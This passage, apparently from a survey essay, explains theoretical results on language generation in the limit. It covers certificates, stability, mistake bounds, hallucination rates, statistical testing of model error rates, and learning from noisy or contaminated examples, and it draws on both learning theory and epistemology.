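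Mansouri and colleagues use an example like this one to show that a learner can eventually become able to certify statements as true, even when no number of examples fixed in advance is always enough. Suppose the odd-numbered statements fall into infinitely many separate infinite groups, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and only one group is true. If it is group i, the first i even-numbered statements are also true, and all other statements are false. A single odd-numbered example reveals the group, and the learner can then certify every statement in it. But the adversary can present the i even-numbered statements first, and i may be any number.

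The two versions of the running example behave differently at almost every level:

| Goal | Exactly one false, true statements only | Exactly one false, with labels | At most one false, true statements only | At most one false, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation in the limit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stable generation | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Certifiable generation | no | yes | no | no |
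| Identification in the limit | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Finite identification | no | yes | no | no |

If exactly one statement is false, the cautious learner from earlier names every statement except the lowest-numbered one it has not seen. If statement 5 is false, its answer eventually becomes K₅ and stays K₅. Without labels, the learner cannot rule out that the adversary is only delaying statement 5. Each unseen statement is missing from one of the remaining candidates, so the only statements they all share are the examples. Once a verifier marks statement 5 false, K₅ is the only candidate left and the learner can certify it.

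If at most one statement is false and the learner sees only true statements, even stability is impossible. As it did against identification, the adversary withholds a statement from the learner's current set, waits for the learner to remove it, then presents it and withholds another. If the learner never removes a withheld statement, that statement may be false, in which case the learner fails. Otherwise every statement is true, so every set the learner named was free of error. The learner then revises a truthful model infinitely often because it cannot tell that the model is truthful.

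### What a stable learner needs

Kalavasis and colleagues had shown that stable generation is harder than generation in the limit, but they left open exactly when it is possible. Mansouri and colleagues answered this with a condition similar to Angluin's tell-tales. Each candidate L must have a finite subset, its witness, such that:

1. Candidates with the same witness share infinitely many statements.
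2. If two candidates each contain the other's witness, they have the same witness.

The learner looks for a candidate that contains all the examples so far and whose witness is among them. It then names everything that the candidates with this witness have in common. Suppose the witness of the truth set K has appeared and the learner selects some candidate L. L contains all the examples, including K's witness. L's witness is one of the examples, so K contains it. By condition 2 the two witnesses are the same, so the learner names the same infinite part of K at this step and every later one.

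To prove that stable generation requires witnesses, Mansouri and colleagues take a learner that succeeds and feed it statements from L, looking each time for a continuation that makes it change its set. Because the learner is stable, it must eventually reach a run of statements after which nothing from L changes its set. The statements in that run become L's witness. The search tries continuations in a fixed order, so two candidates that contain each other's witnesses end up with the same run.

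The condition gives a proof that the at-most-one-false class is not stable without labels. Let T be the witness of K₀. If statement n is not in T, then Kₙ contains T. K₀ contains every statement, so it contains Kₙ's witness. Condition 2 then requires Kₙ to have T as its witness too. This holds for every n outside T, so the candidates with witness T share only the finitely many statements in T, which violates condition 1.

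### What questions add

Mansouri and colleagues also gave the learner a verifier that answers one question at each step, which is enough to obtain every label eventually.

When the learner can ask questions, stable generation is possible for exactly the same classes as ordinary generation. The learner that works through a countable inner-cover only moves down its list of sets and never moves past the first set that lies inside K, so its choice eventually stops changing.

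Certificates remain harder to get. Certifiable generation with questions requires every candidate K to have a finite set of true statements and a finite set of false ones such that all candidates that agree with K about these share infinitely many statements. In the at-most-one-false example, K₅ meets this condition because knowing that statement 5 is false is enough. K₀ does not meet it, because it has no false statements and no finite set of true ones is enough. Certifiable generation is therefore impossible for this class, even though the learner would get a certificate in every world that contains an error.

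Mansouri and colleagues prove that if a class allows certificates with questions, it allows stable generation without questions. A learner without a verifier can list every finite combination of true and false statements that would justify a certificate. At each step it uses the first combination whose true statements have all appeared and none of whose false statements have. This treats missing statements as false, which may be wrong at first, but the learner eventually settles on a correct combination. Questions can therefore add certificates only to classes that a learner could already generate from stably without them.

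The reverse does not hold. Mansouri and colleagues give a counterexample close to the running example. It has two infinite lists, which we can read as the at-most-one-false list and a list of denials, one for each statement, such as "statement 5 is false". If every original statement is true, no denial is true. If statement 5 is false, its denial is the only true one. For each statement, either it or its denial eventually appears among the true examples, so these examples give the learner the same information as labels. The learner can guess that there is no error until a denial appears, so it identifies the truth set with at most one change of guess. But if there is no error, it never gets a certificate, because after any finite number of examples and questions, any one of infinitely many statements might still be false.

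This class is identifiable in the limit but not certifiable, even with questions. Adding statement 0, "statements 1, 2, 3 and so on are all true", would make the class certifiable, but only if the verifier already knew whether statement 0 was true.

### Certificates without identification

A learner can also receive a certificate without ever finding out what the truth set is. If all the candidate truth sets share an infinite core, the learner can certify that core before seeing any evidence.

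Pattern languages provide a less trivial case. In patterns that consist only of variables, such as *xyx*, each variable can stand for any string, including the empty one. With a two-letter alphabet, no learner can identify the languages of these patterns from positive examples. But if the string *aab* appears, the pattern's variables must have stood for pieces of *aab*. Doubling every letter in these pieces gives *aaaabb*, tripling gives *aaaaaabbb*, and so on, so all of these strings belong to the language. The learner can certify an infinite set like this after at most two different examples, with the second needed only if the first is the empty string.

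Mansouri and colleagues show that a learner can still generate stably when the patterns may also contain fixed letters, by using the two shortest strings, with ties broken alphabetically. For the pattern *axbx*, these are *ab* and *aaba*. The two extra letters in *aaba* show where the learner can add more copies, which gives *aaabaa*, *aaaabaaa* and so on. From examples alone, this learner cannot tell whether it has seen the two shortest strings, because a shorter one may still appear. If it can ask questions, it can check the finitely many strings that come before *aaba* and then certify its set.

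When a class has only finitely many infinite candidates, one well-chosen true statement is always enough for a certificate. Each statement in K belongs to a particular group of candidates. There are only finitely many such groups, so infinitely many statements in K belong to exactly the same group. If one of these statements appears, the truth set is in that group, so all the others in this infinite set are true too. An adversary can still delay the certificate by first presenting statements that carry little information. Mansouri and colleagues show that, even with two candidates, the number of such statements can grow exponentially with the square of the size of the candidates' descriptions.

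In infinite classes, a certificate may need any number of examples, even if they are well chosen. Suppose there are two infinite lists, A and B, and either everything on both is true, or everything on one is true and at most 99 statements on the other are. A hundred true statements from list A prove that all of list A is true. With only 99 examples, the learner can't rule out that one of the lists is false apart from those examples, and it can't tell which list that would be, so it can't certify any infinite set. By contrast, if the learner only has to generate in the limit, one well-chosen example is enough for every countable class.

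### Certifying single statements

Certifying a model means vouching for infinitely many statements at once, but a verifier can also certify statements one at a time. With a complete stream of labels, every true statement in the at-most-one-false example eventually receives its label, and the learner can then assert it without risk. Each of these labels arrives after a finite time, though there is no time by which all of them have arrived. A model that asserts only statements already labeled true never makes a false statement, but it tells people nothing that the verifier has not already found out.

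Mathematical proof allows a system to go beyond the verifier's list. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The checker is sound if it accepts only proofs of true statements. Suppose a language model proposes proofs and the system publishes a theorem only after a sound checker accepts its proof. Everything the system publishes is then true from the start, even if the language model is wrong most of the time. The system doesn't need a period of learning, complete coverage of its possible errors, or lasting corrections.

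However, the system cannot assert truths it cannot prove. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if a sound checker works with a fixed, computable set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, some true statements of arithmetic have no proof that it would accept. The system also cannot always determine that a statement has no proof. It can search all possible proofs in order of length and will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise the search never ends. One of Putnam's trial-and-error procedures can still converge on the right answer about whether a proof exists, by answering "no" until it finds one and "yes" afterwards. A system that has found no proof by its time limit can only report that it has not found one.

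Even a trial-and-error procedure that may change its answer any finite number of times cannot decide arithmetical truth. Putnam noted that whatever such a procedure can decide is definable in the language of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetical truth is not definable in that language.

The guarantee also covers only the formal statement. If someone translates a question wrongly into the formal language, the checker may accept a correct proof of something else. And most everyday facts, such as the date of a battle, do not follow from mathematical axioms. A system could derive conclusions from historical records, but the proofs would pass on any errors in the records. Proof checking is therefore a good way to certify answers in mathematics and parts of programming, but it works much less well for the general factual claims people usually mean when they complain about hallucinations.

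### Knowing without knowing that one knows

If everything on the at-most-one-false list is true, the learner that guesses "all true" has a correct belief that it will never give up. Its method would also have reached the truth in every other candidate world. Whether this counts as knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined.

Kevin Kelly made reliability the central standard in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996). In Gierasimczuk's presentation of Kelly's framework, in *Computational Epistemology for Quantifiers*, a method reads more and more of the data and outputs 1 for "correct", 0 for "incorrect", or an exclamation mark to mark its next answer as final. A method that succeeds only in the limit may give the right number forever without ever printing the exclamation mark. According to reliabilism, a true belief can be knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer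 has no proof that the process was reliable. On this view, the missing exclamation mark does not by itself prevent the learner from knowing.

Other philosophers require that no further evidence would make the believer abandon the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this idea with work by Konstantin Genin and Kelly on learners that never exchange a true hypothesis for a false one. The learner that guesses "all true" until a verifier finds an error meets this standard. A learner that begins by guessing that there is an error fails it, because if statement 900 is false, the learner starts with the true hypothesis, switches to "all true" after enough "true" labels, and has to switch back when the label for statement 900 arrives.

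These accounts face a serious objection, which is that the learner guesses "all true" before it has seen any labels. If a stable true belief from a reliable method were enough for knowledge, the learner could know without any evidence that an infinite list contains no errors, as long as that happened to be true. In K₅, it would have started with the same belief for the same reasons.

One might require some evidence first, say 1,000 "true" labels, but this raises a puzzle like those discussed in Bacon's *Inductive Knowledge* (2018). If seeing 1,000 such labels would let the learner know that everything is true, it seems that the learner could work out beforehand that it will see them only if everything is true. Bacon explores theories that accept this advance knowledge and theories on which it becomes available only after the observations. If the learner does have it in advance, it knows something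 substantial about unchecked statements before checking any. Otherwise, it learns something from the actual labels that it could not have worked out by imagining them.

A reliabilist can reply that if evidence had to rule out every alternative, nobody would know any general law, since no number of black ravens rules out a white one. This answers the demand for certainty well, but it does not explain why a belief held after a million labels is better than the same belief held after none. Convergence in the limit cannot explain this, because a method can converge whatever belief it produces at any particular step. An explanation would need an assumption about how soon an error is likely to show up, which makes the question one about probability.

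Philosophers also disagree about whether someone who knows something must know that they know it. Robert Stalnaker has defended a view on which they must, while Timothy Williamson argues that they need not, because knowledge requires a margin for error. In the running example, a learner that guesses "all true" can just as easily believe "my present guess is right and will last", since that claim is true exactly when all the statements are true. The learner can therefore adopt both beliefs together, without being certain of either, and give up both if an error turns up.

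For richer subjects, an inductive method may be unable to work out its own limits. *Inductive Incompleteness* (2006) argues that either such a method cannot allow for its own fallibility, or there is a hypothesis that it cannot infer and it also cannot infer that this hypothesis is out of reach.

Two developers may have identical records of a million correct answers, even though one developer's model is free of errors and the other's has an error nobody has found yet. A reliabilist may be right that only the developer of the error-free model knows it is truthful. But they have the same evidence, so neither can use this difference to decide whether to release their model.

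## How many errors come first, and how often they recur

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it will be wrong in the near future. A guarantee of success in the limit does not provide this, because it allows any behaviour during any finite initial period. For example, a learner that eventually stops making false statements would still eventually stop if its first billion outputs were replaced with random guesses, so both versions meet the same definition of success.

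### The long-run defence of induction

The difficulty is older than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes how the philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction, the practice of expecting new cases to resemble observed ones, in 1938. Reichenbach accepted David Hume's conclusion that nobody can prove induction reliable, and argued only that it works if any method does. His rule is to expect an outcome's long-run share to be close to its share so far. If the outcome has a stable long-run share, the rule eventually gets close to it and stays close. If it has none, no other method can find one either. Reichenbach compared this to the position of a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could.

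One objection to Reichenbach's argument is that many other rules also succeed in the long run. A rule could, for example, add 1,000/n to the share observed in n cases, up to a maximum of 100%. After 2,000 cases its estimate can still be 50 percentage points above the observed share, and getting within 0.1 points can take a million cases, but it converges to the same limit. Wesley Salmon and Laurence BonJour objected that people use induction in the short run, where Reichenbach's argument permits almost any prediction. Reichenbach also compared induction to casting a net in unexplored waters, and Marc Lange replied that this assumes trying has no downside. That assumption fails if a model's false statements do harm while it learns.

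Kevin Kelly responds to the short-run objection by saying that inquirers have aims besides reaching the truth eventually. One is to change their minds as few times as possible on the way, and he argues that only a preference for simpler hypotheses achieves this. In the at-most-one-false example, this aim rules out guessing that some unchecked statement is false.

This restricts the short run, but it limits changes of mind, not false statements. A learner that changes its guess only once could still repeat one false statement billions of times before its label arrives. Avoiding changes of mind can also delay an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when two equally simple hypotheses fit the evidence, a learner may have to withhold judgement, because picking one could lead to an unnecessary change of mind.

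Gerhard Schurz developed Reichenbach's idea differently. His method averages the predictions of several competing methods, giving more weight to those that have done better. In the long run it is as successful as the best of them, whatever happens, and worst-case bounds limit how far behind it can be at any date, including in the short run. The original theorems cover only finitely many methods and do not show that even the best one predicts well. Some of the mistake bounds for language generation come from a similar use of weights.

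### Bayesian confidence in reaching the truth

We can also use probabilities to make claims about the present. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possibility, and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose one Bayesian assigns 1/2 to K₀, 1/4 to K₁, 1/8 to K₂, and so on. If the first ten statements are labeled "true", the probability of K₀ rises to 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. A second Bayesian, who finds late errors more plausible, also assigns 1/2 to K₀ but assigns 1/(2n(n + 1)) to each Kₙ after K₀. The second Bayesian needs about 1,000 "true" labels to become equally confident.

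Both end up with the truth in every candidate world. They disagree about how much ten labels show because they started with different assumptions about where an error is likely to be, and the labels cannot determine which assumptions are better.

On harder questions, a Bayesian can be certain of reaching the truth and still fail. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, considered an agent who sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one at a time, and must judge whether the whole sequence has some property, such as eventually becoming constant. If we write 1 for each false output and 0 for each true one, whether a model's errors will ever stop is a question of this kind. No rule for answering it converges to the right answer on every possible sequence. Yet by a standard theorem, every Bayesian assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which their own opinion fails to converge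 to the right answer.

An agent is open-minded if further evidence could always push its probability that the errors will stop above or below one half. We can easily make such an agent fail by alternating forever between evidence that raises this probability above one half and evidence that lowers it below one half. Belot proved that every prior, open-minded or not, fails on infinitely many sequences, and that any finite beginning can be continued into a sequence on which the prior fails.

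For open-minded agents, failure is even typical in a precise sense. Suppose two players take turns adding a block of digits to the sequence, one trying to make the agent fail and the other trying to make it succeed. The player who wants failure can always win by adding digits that push the agent's opinion one way and then the other.

"Orgulity" is an old word for pride, and Belot concluded that Bayesianism makes a kind of arrogance compulsory. He rejected the reply that an agent may dismiss the troublesome sequences as far-fetched sceptical scenarios. Sceptics usually imagine deceptions that stay hidden, whereas observation eventually refutes every false hypothesis about which sequence the agent is seeing. He also rejected a ban on open-minded priors, because rationality would then require some finite record to settle the question for good, whatever the agent saw afterwards.

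*Pride and Probability* points out that Belot's notion of what is typical comes from topology, not probability. A set can be topologically large and still have a probability of zero, so Belot's result does not show that failure is likely. *Bayesian Humility* (Elga 2016) replies that the argument affects only Bayesians who accept countable additivity, the rule that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Bayesians who drop this rule can doubt that they will converge. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) answers that the supposedly modest probabilities proposed in such replies are deceptive.

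Despite these replies, an agent's certainty that it will converge to the truth is not evidence for anyone else, because every ordinary Bayesian has that certainty, even one with a badly chosen prior. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* adds that the standard results apply only if the assumptions built into the prior are true. Both Bayesians in the running example give zero probability to there being two false statements, so neither can converge to the truth if there are two.

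### The last mistake and the number of mistakes

Suppose the statements on the at-most-one-false list arrive in any order, and the learner must predict whether each one is true before seeing its label. It predicts "true" every time until a label proves it wrong. That label determines the truth set, so the learner makes no more mistakes. It therefore makes at most one mistake, but there is no bound on how late that mistake can come.

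A bound on the number of mistakes applies from the start. In this game the bound is one mistake, so at least 999,999 of the first million predictions are right, although the mistake could come at any point.

The halving method limits the number of mistakes for any finite candidate class. The learner predicts whatever the majority of the remaining candidates imply, then drops every candidate that the label contradicts. When it makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, so it drops at least half. With 1,024 candidates, at most 512 remain after one mistake and 256 after two. After ten mistakes, only the truth set remains. With N candidates, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, so with a million candidates it makes at most 19.

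Gold's learner can make many more mistakes than the halving method when its list of candidates is badly ordered. If at most one of 1,023 statements is false and K₀ is last on the list, Gold's learner can make 1,023 mistakes when every statement is true. The halving method makes none here if it predicts "true" in a tie, because the next statement is true under at least half of the remaining candidates.

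Even if one of these statements is false, the halving method makes only one mistake, far fewer than the ten that the general bound allows. In 1988 Nick Littlestone found, for any class, the exact number of mistakes that the best learner makes in the worst case. This number, called the Littlestone dimension, is the largest number of rounds for which an adversary can choose statements one by one so that, whatever labels it has given so far, both labels for the next statement are still possible. The adversary can force that many mistakes by always giving the label that the learner did not predict, and the best learner never makes more. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) uses Littlestone's result as a point of comparison.

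The dimension can be finite even if the class is infinite. For an infinite list of statements of which at most one is false, the dimension is 1, because once one statement is labeled false, all the others must be true. If at most k statements can be false, the dimension is k.

Some classes that labelled examples can identify have no mistake bound. Suppose again that a statement is false exactly when its number is a multiple of some unknown m. The adversary picks 1,024 prime numbers as possible values of m, multiplies 512 of them together, and asks about the statement with that number. The statement is false if m is one of those 512 primes and true if it is one of the others. The adversary gives the opposite of whatever label the learner predicts and keeps the 512 primes that fit. It can repeat this, halving the remaining primes each time, until it has forced ten mistakes. By starting with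 more primes, it can force any number of mistakes. But if the statements arrive in numerical order, a learner that predicts "true" until the first "false" label makes only one mistake, because that label reveals m.

### Few mistakes without any feedback

The halving method requires the right label after each prediction. A learner that generates from true examples alone is not told which of its outputs were mistakes. In May 2026, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold proved in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* that such a learner can still make at most log₂ N mistakes for a class of N infinite candidates, the same bound as the halving method.

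Their learner gives each candidate a weight of 1 at the start and then repeats these steps:

1. It outputs the statement with the most support, out of those that have not yet appeared as examples. A statement's support is the total weight of the candidates that contain it.
2. When the next example arrives, it drops every candidate that lacks this example.
3. It doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that lacks the learner's own output.

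If one of the candidates in step 3 is the truth set, the output was a mistake. Doubling a candidate's weight makes the learner more likely to choose statements from that candidate next time. This reduces the risk of further mistakes if the truth set is a candidate under which the learner would already have made many.

The bound holds because the total weight never goes up. The learner could have output the statement that then arrived as the example, so its actual output had at least as much support. Among the candidates that contain exactly one of the two statements, those with the output therefore weigh at least as much as those with the example. Step 2 removes the first group and step 3 doubles the second, so the learner removes at least as much weight as it adds, and the total stays at N or below. The truth set starts with a weight of 1, is never dropped, and doubles with every mistake.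 After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot be more than N, so M is at most log₂ N.

A learner can make few mistakes and still make its last one very late. Suppose two candidates share exactly a million statements, and the adversary presents all of those first. At step 1,000,001 the learner has to output something that belongs to at most one of the candidates, and the adversary can make it wrong by continuing with the other. This is the learner's only mistake. For finite classes, the same learner achieves both the log₂ N bound and the earliest possible guarantee on the time of the last mistake. For every N there is a class for which no learner can guarantee fewer than log₂ N mistakes, rounded down.

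When the list of candidates is infinite, no single number limits the mistakes for the whole class, so the bound depends on the truth set's position on the list. The learner now gives candidate i a starting weight of 1/i² and doubles the number of candidates it considers at each step. If the truth set is candidate i, the learner makes at most 3 log₂ i + 0.72 mistakes, which is 30 for the thousandth candidate and 60 for the millionth.

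These numbers are small because the positions in the list are small. If we list the candidates from shortest description to longest, a candidate with a description of b bits is among the first 2ᵇ⁺¹, so the bound is a little more than 3b mistakes. If describing the truth set takes a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, the bound is about 24 billion. The learner would also have to compare more than 10¹⁵ candidates by its fiftieth step. The theorem is about how much information the examples contain, and it does not provide a practical training method.

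With infinite lists, a learner must also choose between making few mistakes and making its last mistake early. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* proves this with a class in which each candidate has its own infinite block of statements and also contains a finite initial part of every earlier candidate's block. Suppose the adversary has just presented the shared part of candidate 1's block. The learner can continue with the rest of that block, which is true only if candidate 1 is the truth set, or output something that belongs to later candidates. If it switches to a later candidate and candidate 1 is the truth set, it makes a late mistake. Staying with candidate 1 is a mistake if the truth set comes later, and the learner then faces the same choice at candidate 2 and so on. A learner that always protects the earliest candidate therefore makes at least i − 1 mistakes when the truth set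 is candidate i. For the thousandth candidate, that is 999 mistakes instead of 30.

The learner with the logarithmic bound still makes only finitely many mistakes on every stream, so it eventually stops making them. But even for a fixed truth set, there may be no fixed number of examples after which it has made its last mistake in every ordering.

### Mistakes up to a fixed date

Li and colleagues asked how many mistakes a generator can make in its first T outputs, in the worst case over all truth sets and examples. They call generation "no-regret" if this number grows more slowly than T, so that the worst-case share of mistakes goes to zero. Christiano's target for low-stakes alignment is the same type of guarantee, with a total shortfall that grows like the square root of T.

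Generation in the limit guarantees that a learner eventually stops making errors, but it sets no fixed limit on how many come first. Suppose that all but finitely many statements are true, and that the false ones could be any finite set. There are countably many such truth sets, so by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem a learner can generate from them in the limit. Suppose the learner produces a million outputs while the adversary picks only examples that the learner has not already asserted. The learner may not assert a statement that has already appeared as an example, so none of its outputs is among the examples. The truth set could therefore be everything except those outputs, which would make all of them false. The same argument works for any number of outputs, so the examples never rule out that everything the learner has asserted so far is false.

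Another of their examples is a class where a learner can limit itself to one mistake over any fixed number of outputs, but not if it continues forever. The statements come in blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, with at most one false statement in each block. If the learner knows that it has to produce a million outputs, it can take them all from one large enough block without repeating any, and so make at most one mistake. But every block is finite, so a learner that continues forever must keep moving to new blocks, and the adversary can make it assert a false statement in infinitely many of them.

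Such a learner can still make its mistakes very rare. It can work in phases of 10, 100, 1,000 outputs and so on, using a new, large enough block for each. By the millionth output it is in its sixth phase, so it has made at most six mistakes. With longer phases, the number of mistakes can grow as slowly as we like, although it never stops growing.

Li and colleagues also showed that if a class has finite Littlestone dimension d, a generator that sees only true examples can keep its mistakes in the first T outputs to d log(1 + T/d), up to a constant factor. For d = 1 and a million outputs, their formula allows at most about 21 mistakes, compared with one for prediction with labels. For some classes no generator can avoid this logarithmic growth, so without feedback, mistakes can keep accumulating slowly instead of stopping at a fixed number.

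In prediction with correct labels, the worst-case number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to T. In generation, almost every rate of growth in between occurs for some class. We therefore cannot infer the number of errors from the fact that a class allows generation. A generator may make a handful of errors in its first million outputs for one such class and a million for another.

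### Errors that never stop but become rare

One can also ask how often mistakes occur in the long run, rather than whether there is a last one. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) defines the hallucination rate as the limiting share of steps at which the learner's output is wrong. This rate can be zero even if the learner makes infinitely many errors, as long as they become increasingly rare.

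There is a class for which the error rate can be zero even though the errors cannot be made to stop. It is built on a tree in which every branch splits in two at each level, and each node at level n holds n statements. The true statements are exactly those along one endless path from the root.

When an example from some node appears, every other statement in that node must also be true, so the learner can safely output one of them. It can err only when the adversary presents the last remaining statement in a node. Finishing the first 100 levels takes 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5,050 examples, so the learner makes at most 100 errors in 5,050 steps, or about 2%, and at most 1,000 errors in 500,500 steps, or about 0.2%. But the errors never end, because each time the adversary finishes a node, the learner's next output can lie beyond at most one of the two branches, and the adversary continues along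 the other.

Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that for every error rate above zero, up to 100%, there is a class for which that rate is the lowest a learner can achieve. The rate is 100% for the class in which any infinite set of statements may be the truth set. Every output is false in that case because the adversary can always present a statement with a higher number than any that has appeared or that the learner has output.

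A low hallucination rate can hide a lot of false content if the learner is allowed to repeat itself. A model that keeps repeating one true statement, but makes a new false one every hundredth time, has a hallucination rate of 1% even though all of its distinct statements except one are false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also studied learners that are not allowed to repeat an output, and found that each rate is again the best possible for some class.

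The short-run objection also applies to a low error rate in the limit, because that is a long-run guarantee. In the class where any finite set of statements may be false, a learner can achieve a limiting error rate of zero for every truth set even if its first million outputs are all false. To rule this out, the bound must hold at each date for every truth set that is still possible, as no-regret generation requires.

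Tolerating increasingly rare errors can also make a model more informative. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, give the example of a learner that makes a mistake only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes 19 mistakes in the first million steps and never stops making them, but its share of correct outputs tends to 100%. They show that when the stream permanently leaves out most true statements, a learner allowed such errors can cover much more of the truth than one that must eventually stop making them. In the most extreme case, its coverage can approach all of the truth set, while the coverage guaranteed for the other learner approaches zero.

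### What a clean sample shows

All these bounds depend on the assumption that the candidate class contains the truth set. A developer can avoid this assumption by testing a finished model on a random sample. The test gives an upper bound on how often the model is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't prove that the model is free of error.

Suppose that a fraction p of the model's answers is false, and a verifier checks n answers drawn independently at random. The probability of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. For large n, this probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n checks find no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

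With 3,000 clean checks, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about one in 1,000. If the true rate were that high or higher, a sample of 3,000 would turn out clean at most about 5% of the time. Concluding that there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is below one in 1,000 would also require a prior. A Bayesian who began by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would reach almost the same figure, but one who had strong reasons to expect errors would not.

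The calculation makes several assumptions:

- **The sample resembles actual use.** The checked answers must come from the same mix of questions that users will ask. A clean sample of easy questions does not limit the error rate on hard ones, and the facts or the questions may change after the test.
- **The checks are independent.** Three thousand versions of the same question provide little more evidence than one.
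- **The verdicts are right.** A verifier who misses half of the errors only supports a limit of about one in 500.
- **The model stays the same.** If a check finds an error and the developers correct the model, the corrected model needs a new sample.
- **The developers do not select the result.** If they test 20 models that each have an error rate of one in 1,000, about one of them will pass a test of 3,000 checks by luck.

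A limit of one in 1,000 may also be too high for a widely used model. At that rate, a model that answers ten million questions a day would give 10,000 false answers daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million checks without an error, and lowering it to one in a billion takes three billion.

The limit, 3/n, is above zero for every n. Suppose a model asserts every statement on the at-most-one-false list when asked about it, users ask about statement k with probability 1/2ᵏ, and statement 20 is false. The model's error rate is then about one in a million, and it has a 99.7% chance of passing 3,000 random checks. If it passes, the conclusion that its error rate is below one in 1,000 will be correct, but anyone who asks about statement 20 will still get a false answer.

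## Feedback that is wrong, selective or out of date

Most results about labelled examples assume that the verifier is always right, that every statement eventually gets a verdict, and that true statements stay true. A single wrong label can mislead Gold's learner, which guesses the first candidate that fits all the labels. If every statement on the at-most-one-false list is true but the verifier marks statement 5 false, the learner guesses K₅ and keeps that guess because it fits all the labels.

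More feedback can cancel out random errors in verdicts, and faster feedback can reduce the number of outdated answers, though not to zero. Neither helps if a verifier makes the same error every time or never checks certain statements.

### False statements among the examples

Suppose exactly one statement on the list is false. Positive examples are normally enough to find it. But if the stream may include one false statement, the adversary can present the whole list. Any statement could then be the false one, so the learner cannot identify the truth set. It can still generate true statements, because if it always asserts the statement numbered one above the highest it has seen, it will eventually get past the false one.

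Raman and Raman (2025) proved in *Generation from Noisy Examples* that generation remains possible for every countable class if the number of false examples is finite. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) give a short argument for this in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*. They add to the class every set that differs from a candidate by only finitely many statements. The larger class is still countable and contains the set of everything in the stream, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner will eventually assert only new statements from that set. After some step, all the false statements in the set have already appeared, so any new statement from it is true.

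Uncountable classes can be much more fragile. Bai and colleagues found one from which a learner can generate if the examples are perfect, but not if the stream contains a single false statement or omits a single true one. It builds on the earlier class with two infinite lists, where either every statement on list A is true or all but finitely many on list B are. No learner can generate from that earlier class without feedback. The new class adds one more statement as a signal. If the signal is true, all but finitely many statements on list B are true, and if it is false, every statement on list A is true. With perfect examples, the learner can assert statements from list A until the signal appears and then switch to list B.

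An adversary that may leave out one true statement can leave out the signal, and one that may insert a false statement can present the signal at the start whether or not it is true. Either way, the learner can no longer infer anything from the signal and faces the original problem again. For every number i, Bai and colleagues use several signals to construct a class that tolerates i false examples, or i missing ones, but not i + 1.

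A learner may also need to know a limit on how many of its examples are false. Suppose there are two possibilities. In the first, everything on list B is true and list A is any mixture of true and false statements. In the second, everything on list B is false and the true statements are exactly those on list A from some point onwards. If the learner knows that at most ten examples are false, it can wait for eleven statements from list B. At least one of them must be true, so all of list B is true. If the number of false examples is finite but unknown, no number of statements from list B is enough to show this, and Bai and colleagues prove that no learner succeeds.

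Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, asked when a learner can be guaranteed to stop making mistakes by a deadline that does not depend on the order of the examples. Suppose the statements form infinitely many infinite columns, each entirely true or entirely false, with at least one true column. If every example is true, one is enough, because the rest of its column must be true too. If one example may be false, the learner can be sure of a column only after seeing two examples from it, and an adversary choosing the examples can delay this by taking each one from a new column. Li and Zhang prove that there is then no such deadline, even one that varies with which statements are true.

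They also found that if a class has a deadline with one false example, it also has a deadline, possibly a later one, with any other fixed number of false examples. When a single deadline covers the whole class, each additional false example at most squares the number of examples needed, for instance from 10 to 100 and then to 10,000.

### When the errors never stop

As a collection of text grows, the number of false statements in it usually grows too. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore allowed infinitely many false examples and let the adversary omit any number of true statements. They proved that a learner can still generate from every countable class if the share of false examples tends to zero. Their learner ranks the candidates and moves a candidate down whenever too many examples lie outside it. The truth set moves down only finitely many times, while unsuitable candidates keep moving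 down.

If the share of false examples may stay at some level c, a learner can still generate from every class with at most 1/c candidates, but not from some larger finite classes. For c = 10%, it can always succeed with ten candidates but not always with eleven. Suppose the statements fall into eleven infinite groups, exactly one of which is false, and the adversary takes a statement from each group in turn. The stream is the same whichever group is false, and only about 9% of the examples are false, which is within the limit. The learner must use at least one group infinitely often, and that group may be the false one. A verifier could identify the false group by checking one statement from each.

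False examples do more damage to breadth. Kleinberg and Wei's guarantee of covering half of the truth still holds if there are finitely many. If there are infinitely many, however rare, then for some classes no learner can guarantee any fixed share above zero. Mehrotra and colleagues show that a learner can recover part of the guarantee if the adversary cannot present hard statements too early. For instance, if the nth example, when true, is always among the first 2n true statements, a learner can cover nearly a quarter of the truth despite infinitely many false examples, provided their share tends to zero. They compare this to curriculum learning, in which developers train a model on easier material first.

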